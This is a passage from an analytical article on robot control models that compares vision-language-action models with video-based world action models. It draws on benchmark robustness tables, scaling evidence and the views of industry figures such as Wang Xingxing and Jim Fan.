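LingBot-VLA 2.0 had three times as much pretraining data as the original, counting the human video, and several design changes. Wu and colleagues compared the two versions on nine tasks. On one robot, the success rate rose from 30.0% to 34.4%. The reported rates for each task are all multiples of ten, which suggests ten attempts per task, so the gain would be four more successes in ninety attempts. On the other robot, the average stayed at 15.6%, but results on single tasks changed sharply, with success at taking a bowl out of a microwave dropping from 100% to 30%.

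The formula gives a β of about 0.06 for the better of these two results, far below either value in the illustrative example. Four successes are weak evidence, particularly when the design changed along with the data. But the benchmark also awards points for partial progress, and the same robot's progress score rose from 58.2% to 66.2%, which gives a β of about 0.19. The exponent therefore depends a good deal on what counts as an error. The robots got further through each task but often failed at the final placement or release, which is where Wang said in August 2026 that they fail.

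One result in the paper does favour the weak reading, with "architecture" taken in its strict sense. The team compared an ordinary dense network with a mixture of experts, a network that uses only a few of its parts for each input. With the same hours of training data and the same number of active parameters, the mixture of experts had lower error both on the training data and on held-out actions from the benchmark tasks.

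The content of the training data matters at least as much as the number of hours. *Physical AI* lists a study of single tasks recorded with handheld grippers. Success in new places with new objects grew roughly as a power law in the number of places and objects recorded, while further demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. *Teach and Grow* (2026) also concludes from existing studies that variety often helps more than repetition. A company that films the same table for another thousand hours may therefore see the plateau that the strong reading predicts and blame its model.

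The plateau can also be real. Generalist AI found a power law in its 270,000 hours of data, but its small models stopped improving as they were given more, so the strong reading is correct for those models. The remedy was a bigger model, which fits Huang's remark about parameters better than Wang's call for a new architecture. Data can also improve data efficiency. In another study in the survey, pretraining on many tasks cut the data needed for a particular task to between a third and a fifth of what it had been.

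### The data narrative and the model narrative

*What Matters* (2026), a preprint that reviews more than 200 papers, addresses almost the same question as Wang. It contrasts a "data narrative", in which robots improve because their datasets grow, with a "model narrative", in which they improve because of architecture and training objectives. It concludes that varied data does most to raise success in conditions similar to those of training, while the model and its training objective do most to preserve success when conditions change.

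Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark on which leading VLAs succeed more than 90% of the time. On LIBERO-PRO, a modified version that moves or replaces the objects, rewords the instructions or rearranges the scene, the same models can fall to 0.0%. Some carried out the usual grasp even when an irrelevant item had replaced the target, so they had apparently memorized a motion for each layout. This also somewhat weakens a result that supports Wang's emphasis on models. A variant of the model OpenVLA went from 76.5% to 97.1% on ordinary LIBERO through changes to how it outputs actions and to its training objective, but a memorized motion can pass that test.

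The preprint argues that the problem lies in the model, since the policies fail at the very first moment, before small errors can compound along the robot's path. If compounding errors were the cause, more data from the states the robot visits would help. The preprint infers instead that the policies rely on shortcuts, and that only changing what the training objective rewards can fix this.

That inference is premature, because a shortcut works only if the demonstrations allow it. A model can ignore a cup's position and still imitate the operator perfectly if the cup is always in the same spot, but the ordinary imitation objective penalizes ignoring it when the demonstrations put the cup in a hundred spots. The preprint recommends datasets structured to expose such shortcuts, and the handheld-gripper study found that success in new places increases with the variety of the data. The preprint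 also acknowledges that its sample overrepresents world-model research and that most of its evidence on robustness comes from one family of benchmarks.

The split is still useful because Wang's latest complaint is about changed conditions, and most of the encouraging scaling results are not. LingBot-VLA 2.0 sorted groceries into a refrigerator successfully in 60.0% of trials when the set-up matched its training, but in only 13.3% when the testers moved the robot's starting point by up to ten centimetres and swapped in unfamiliar fruit and drinks. π0.5 fell from 46.7% to 6.7%. On a stove-cleaning task, where only the starting point changed, LingBot-VLA 2.0 fell from 66.7% to 40.0%, despite tens of thousands of hours of pretraining. Demonstrations from more starting points might reduce that drop, as might a different model, but the test doesn't show which would be cheaper.

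## The second premise: vision-language-action models are too simple

Wang would blame the model for failures like these. He thinks the VLA design is too simple, and that models that learn to predict video could eventually perform better.

### What captioned pictures leave out

The usual case against the VLA starts from its backbone, the large pretrained network that engineers turn into a robot controller. Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs* argues that because the backbone has learned mainly from still pictures and text, it can describe the world but not predict what will change once the robot acts. A network can correctly answer "What is on the table?" without encoding two facts a robot needs: how far the cup's handle sticks out, and that the cup will slide if a finger pushes it.

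A VLA therefore has to learn how things move largely from robot recordings, which are the scarcest data. *ZimaBlue* (2026), which introduces a video-based model, says this places a heavier burden on those recordings. A video model has already been trained on footage of cups sliding and cloth folding. It still needs robot recordings to learn which commands lead from one frame to the next, but *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is easier to learn. That seems plausible, since moving a gripper ten centimetres to the left takes much the same commands whether it holds a cup or a plate.

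But a VLA can learn about motion in other ways, as VLA-JEPA does by predicting future frames. Cheap data tends to be hard to transfer to a robot, as the data pyramid suggests. The Decoder's *World action models give robots the ability to simulate consequences* gives first-person video of people as the extreme case.

Wang himself concedes another drawback, which is that generating good video takes a lot of computing power.

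### Rival definitions and rival remedies

Chen Jianyu of Robotera spoke at the same conference as Wang in August 2025 and told reporters that the field was converging on the VLA, but he uses the term very broadly. In Huanqiu's *对话星动纪元陈建宇* (2025), he counts any robot that sees, communicates in language and carries out physical tasks as a VLA, and treats world models as one direction in which VLAs are developing. By this definition Wang's preferred design is itself a VLA, and the two men disagree much less than they appear to. Robotera has also released a video-prediction model, VPP, which Zhang and colleagues list among the earliest world action models (WAMs).

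Chen did disagree with Wang about results. He said his robots already worked at more than 70% of human efficiency in some industrial settings, and he expected 90% the following year. He credited the end-to-end design, in which one model turns images directly into commands, without separate stages for recognition and planning. This rebuts the claim that VLAs are useless, but Wang's complaint is mostly about unfamiliar settings, and a factory station is a familiar one.

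Wang Xiaogang, a co-founder of SenseTime and chairman of ACE Robotics, also faults VLAs but proposes a different remedy. According to TMTPost's *SenseTime Co-founder Calls for a Human-Centred Reset of Embodied AI* (2025), he thinks robots will never understand the physical world from articles and pictures. He wants to record people doing everyday tasks with first-person cameras, motion capture, and force and touch sensors, and train a world model on the recordings. Engineers would then adapt that model to each kind of robot.

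His proposal also challenges Wang Xingxing. A film of a hand squeezing a sponge doesn't record how hard the hand presses, so a model can generate a convincing squeeze and still get the force wrong. Wang Xiaogang says realistic images are not enough and that a model must capture what happens when someone pushes an object. Wang Xingxing's answer, in his August 2026 speech, was to add some real-robot data to the video. That could supply the missing force measurements, but only if the robots have sensors to record them.

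Huang Guan, founder of GigaAI, a Chinese developer of robot models, called Wang's view "too amateurish". His company has since moved a long way towards it. *GigaBrain-0* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Huang co-wrote, presented a VLA that controls the robot and learns partly from data generated by world models. By March 2026 the company was building the controller itself on a video backbone, as *GigaWorld-Policy* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.5* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2026) followed in July with a faster version. Building two such models suggests that Huang doesn't consider video-based control a foolish idea, though it doesn't show that Wang had good reasons for his view in August 2025. GigaWorld-Policy also used about 6,700 hours of robot data, so GigaAI still had to collect or obtain such data after changing the design.

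Jim Fan of Nvidia criticized VLAs in December 2025, then declared them dead in April 2026 and named world action models (WAMs) as their successors. He helped develop DreamZero, the 14-billion-parameter WAM. The DreamZero paper, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, reports that the model generalized to new tasks and environments more than twice as well as leading VLAs. Nvidia also says that WAMs adapt to a new robot with fewer demonstrations, which is close to the weak reading of Wang's claim. But Nvidia develops video models and sells the processors that run them, so it has much to gain if Fan is right.

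Wang Zhongyuan of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence expects the VLA to survive, and so far it has. Five months after Fan's declaration, *OpenWAM* (2026) compared published results across the main benchmarks and found no substantial gap in overall success between VLAs and WAMs. It lists two WAMs and two VLAs, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and Qwen-RobotManip, among the standout models.

### Seven ways to disturb a robot

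Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Huawei, tested directly whether WAMs cope better when conditions change. They used two simulated benchmarks. LIBERO-Plus simulates one robot arm and has 40 basic tasks. RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which the team built, simulates two arms and has 50 tasks.

The team changed one thing at a time. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, it moved the head camera up to 15% closer and turned it by up to five degrees, or shifted the starting angle of each joint by up to about 13 degrees. In other tests it reworded the instructions, recoloured the lights, changed the walls and table, or added blur or fog to the images. In the layout test it scattered 3 to 15 irrelevant objects on the table and moved the target, typically by a couple of centimetres. Each model made 50 attempts at every task under every condition, so each figure below is based on 2,500 attempts.

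| RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, success in % | π0.5 (VLA) | X-VLA (VLA) | MOTUS (hybrid) | LingBot-VA (WAM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 78.4 | 65.6 | 87.0 | 92.1 |
| Camera | 45.6 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 28.9 |
| Robot's starting pose | 27.6 | 65.2 | 85.0 | 36.2 |
| Wording | 74.4 | 64.4 | 83.2 | 87.3 |
| Lighting | 49.6 | 63.1 | 84.6 | 89.0 |
| Background | 71.7 | 58.6 | 84.4 | 91.3 |
| Image noise | 64.9 | 49.7 | 43.1 | 80.9 |
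| Layout | 56.8 | 34.8 | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| Average of the seven changes | 55.8 | 51.3 | 69.2 | 71.6 |

LingBot-VA did best under five of the seven changes. Zhang and colleagues give it a total of 74.2%, against 58.6% for π0.5, but those totals include the undisturbed scenes. LingBot-VA led π0.5 by 13.7 points in those scenes and by an average of 15.8 points under the seven changes, so most of its lead reflects better performance in general, not greater robustness. LingBot-VA kept 78% of its undisturbed success rate and π0.5 kept 71%, but X-VLA, a VLA that started much lower, also kept 78%.

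The training data may explain part of the pattern. For each task, the RoboTwin dataset contains 50 demonstrations in a clean scene and 500 in randomized ones. The randomization swaps textures and adds stray objects, so the training data probably included some of the changes on which LingBot-VA did best.

LingBot-VA did badly when the camera or the starting pose changed. Its success rate fell from 92.1% to 36.2% when the arms started in a slightly different position, in the same room and on the same task. Zhang and colleagues conclude that video pretraining gives limited help when the geometry of the scene changes. This makes sense, because video can teach a model what a cup looks like in dim light, but only robot recordings show how a point in one camera's image relates to the joint angles of one arm. The result also counts against Wang's argument, since his complaint in August 2026 was that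 robots fail after small changes. MOTUS, a hybrid that combines a video model with a separate vision-language model, did almost as well from a new starting pose, though it was the worst of the four when the camera moved.

On LIBERO-Plus, a VLA came first.

| LIBERO-Plus, success in % | Type | Nothing changed | Camera | Starting pose | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | VLA | 96.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 85.7 |
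| Cosmos-Policy | WAM | 98.5 | 75.8 | 63.3 | 82.2 |
| ABot-M0 | VLA | 98.6 | 60.4 | 67.9 | 80.5 |
| GE-Act | WAM | 94.4 | 60.7 | 77.0 | 80.3 |
| VLA-JEPA | VLA that also predicts the future | 97.2 | 64.2 | 67.7 | 77.9 |
| HoloBrain0-GD | VLA | 96.7 | 65.5 | 58.2 | 74.0 |
| X-VLA | VLA | 98.1 | 23.4 | 89.7 | 71.4 |
| π0, rerun by the team | VLA | 91.3 | 61.0 | 40.8 | 69.4 |
| RIPT-VLA | VLA | 97.5 | 55.2 | 31.2 | 68.4 |
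| OpenVLA-OFT | VLA | 97.6 | 55.6 | 21.7 | 67.9 |
| π0-FAST | VLA | 85.5 | 65.1 | 21.6 | 61.6 |
| π0, earlier published result | VLA | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 53.6 |
| UniVLA | VLA | 95.2 | 1.8 | 46.2 | 42.9 |

Both WAMs did well, and most of the VLAs did clearly worse. But the ranking depends heavily on which VLA is used for the comparison. It also depends on the implementation. Rerunning π0 in a different one raised its score by 15.8 points, as much as LingBot-VA's average lead over π0.5 on the other benchmark. LingBot-VA beat the VLAs π0.5 and X-VLA on RoboTwin, but in a table in *Faster-WAM* (2026) it scores below both on LIBERO-Plus, at 69.5%.

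Zhang and colleagues left out DreamZero, the basis of Fan's boldest claim. The released version cannot run these benchmarks without retraining, which would cost too much, and it takes more than 15 minutes to warm up.

The study also measures the computing burden that Wang concedes. On the same device, π0.5 took 63 milliseconds to compute a chunk of commands, X-VLA 195, GE-Act 300, Cosmos-Policy 390 and MOTUS 1,175. LingBot-VA took 480 milliseconds with its settings for real robots, but 5,230 with those it used on RoboTwin, where it refines its predicted frames in 25 steps instead of three. Its chunk of 32 commands lasts little more than a second at the benchmark's control rate, so it scored its 74.2% while taking at least four times as long to compute a movement as the robot took to make it. A simulator can wait for the next command, but on a real robot, objects may move during the delay.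 The study gives no robustness results for LingBot-VA's faster settings.

### Better architecture or more video?

Even if WAMs clearly outperformed VLAs, the cause would be unclear, because a WAM usually differs from a VLA in both its training objective and its pretraining. Nvidia trained Cosmos 3, its latest base for WAMs, on 348 million videos of real-world motion and only 8 million samples of actions. If a robot built on a model like this copes better with a new room, Huang Qingqiu and the other advocates of data could say that more data had solved the problem, as they predicted.

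Cosmos-Policy, for example, skips general training on robot data and goes straight from its video backbone to demonstrations of the tasks, yet it came within four points of π0.5, which had learned from many robots and from the web. This is good evidence for the weak reading of Wang's claim, that another design can manage with less robot data, and Zhang and colleagues conclude much the same. But video replaced the missing robot data, so the comparison is poor evidence about architecture. LingBot-VA doesn't support even the weak reading, since it was trained on about 16,000 hours of robot data.

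To separate the two causes, researchers would have to change the backbone and keep the objective fixed, or the reverse. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) takes the first approach. It attaches action experts to the vision-language model Qwen3.5-2B and to backbones with other kinds of pretraining, including video, image editing, and images without text. All the resulting models learn to predict a compressed form of the future scene from the current frame alone. The Qwen version is a VLA with an added objective, so a robot model can learn to predict the future and still be a VLA. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because each action expert copies the shape of its backbone.

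Other results suggest that pretraining and design both matter. The VPP paper reports that video pretraining was crucial to the model's gains. Faster-WAM and the older Fast-WAM share the same pretrained video model and do about equally well on ordinary LIBERO, but Faster-WAM copes better with the changes in LIBERO-Plus. The Faster-WAM paper attributes this to putting more of the network's capacity into the video part and less into the action part. This supports Wang in the strict sense of "architecture", but the comparison is between two WAMs, so it isn't evidence against VLAs.

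*Beyond Task Success* (2026) looks at how the models behave instead of how often they succeed. It reports that WAMs often made more progress with the target object and disturbed irrelevant objects less, and that their internal activity was more closely related to future states. This is what we would expect if predicting the future helped. But the evidence is correlational, and it comes from simulated benchmarks and publicly released models that also differ in their training data.

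The results in *OpenWAM* are harder to reconcile with Wang's argument. The team built a WAM itself, so the results run against its own interests. WAMs did better in familiar conditions, but VLAs generalized better to unfamiliar ones. The team's model beat the three strongest VLAs on ordinary LIBERO but trailed them by a clear margin on LIBERO-Plus. This is nearly the reverse of what Wang and Fan would predict, and it conflicts with Zhang and colleagues' more favourable view of WAMs. The two studies tested different models, and the best VLAs had improved between March and September 2026. *OpenWAM* also concludes that enough varied pretraining data can make up for the weakness of either design, which is close to what Lang Xianpeng originally told Wang.

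### What Unitree built

Unitree probably began its own work on video in 2024, the date indicated by Wang's 2025 speech. The Chinese texts of his 2026 speech give early 2020, most likely because Wang misspoke or the transcription is wrong. According to those texts, he shelved the work within a year and returned to it in 2025, so a 2020 start would leave an unexplained gap of four years.

The first public result came five weeks after his 2025 speech. Unitree's *UnifoLM-WMA-0* (2025) describes a video generation model that the company fine-tuned on Open-X, a public collection of robot recordings. The model can predict the coming interaction to help an attached action module choose commands. It can also take a series of commands and generate what the cameras would see, which gives developers synthetic training data. Unitree showed the predictions next to real footage but published no task success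 rates.

Unitree released its own VLA model, *UnifoLM-VLA-0*, in January 2026, less than half a year after Wang had called such models simplistic. The company started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an ordinary vision-language model, and trained it further on spatial reasoning and then on about 340 hours of robot data selected from public datasets. It also added constraints that tie each command to the change it produces in the scene. Unitree was therefore trying to fix the weakness Wang had complained about while keeping the VLA design.

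VLA-0 used only 340 hours of robot data and averaged 98.7% on ordinary LIBERO, slightly above π0.5's 96.9%. This looks like the data efficiency Wang was hoping for. However, a high score on ordinary LIBERO is weak evidence of generalization, as UniVLA's drop on LIBERO-Plus shows. On Unitree's G1 humanoid, a single policy performed 12 kinds of task, all in its training data. Unitree says the robot kept working when people disturbed it, but reports no trials with unfamiliar objects or in unfamiliar rooms.

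UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, a "world-language-action" model with 6 billion parameters, followed in September 2026. According to 智东西's *不只强在硬件！宇树6B具身大脑拿下7项开源SOTA，对标GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it combines perception, reasoning and action with the prediction of future changes. But its reasoning still relies on a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-4B, which Unitree trained on more than 5 million examples of reasoning about physical scenes. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World-Language-Action Model for Unified World Modeling, Language Reasoning, and Action Synthesis*, had proposed a similar combination in June, with a model that predicts subtasks in words, images of subgoals and robot actions together. Chen Jianyu would readily call both models VLAs.

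WLA-1.0 learned from about 2,500 hours of real-robot data, seven times as much as VLA-0. It covers 64 tasks, 54 at a table and 10 with the whole body, including folding towels, making a bed and taking out the rubbish. Unitree changed the design and the amount of data together, so we can't tell from its progress which change helped. According to 凤凰网科技's *宇树科技开源UnifoLM-WLA-1.0具身基座模型* (2026), the company claims that the model generalizes across tasks and across different grippers and hands. Wang's 80/80 test requires a different kind of generalization, to unfamiliar rooms.

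Three days before that release, Unitree published a 38-second film of a G1 fighting a human boxer. The robot blocks a punch, backs away from a kick and hits back, and no remote control is visible. 电科技's *宇树开源了新大脑* (2026) reports Unitree's statement that a separate world model, UnifoLM-X2-1.0, drove the robot in real time. If that is true, Unitree has made a world model fast enough for at least one demanding task. Boxing requires less precision than picking up a cup, though, because a punch can land a few centimetres off and still count.
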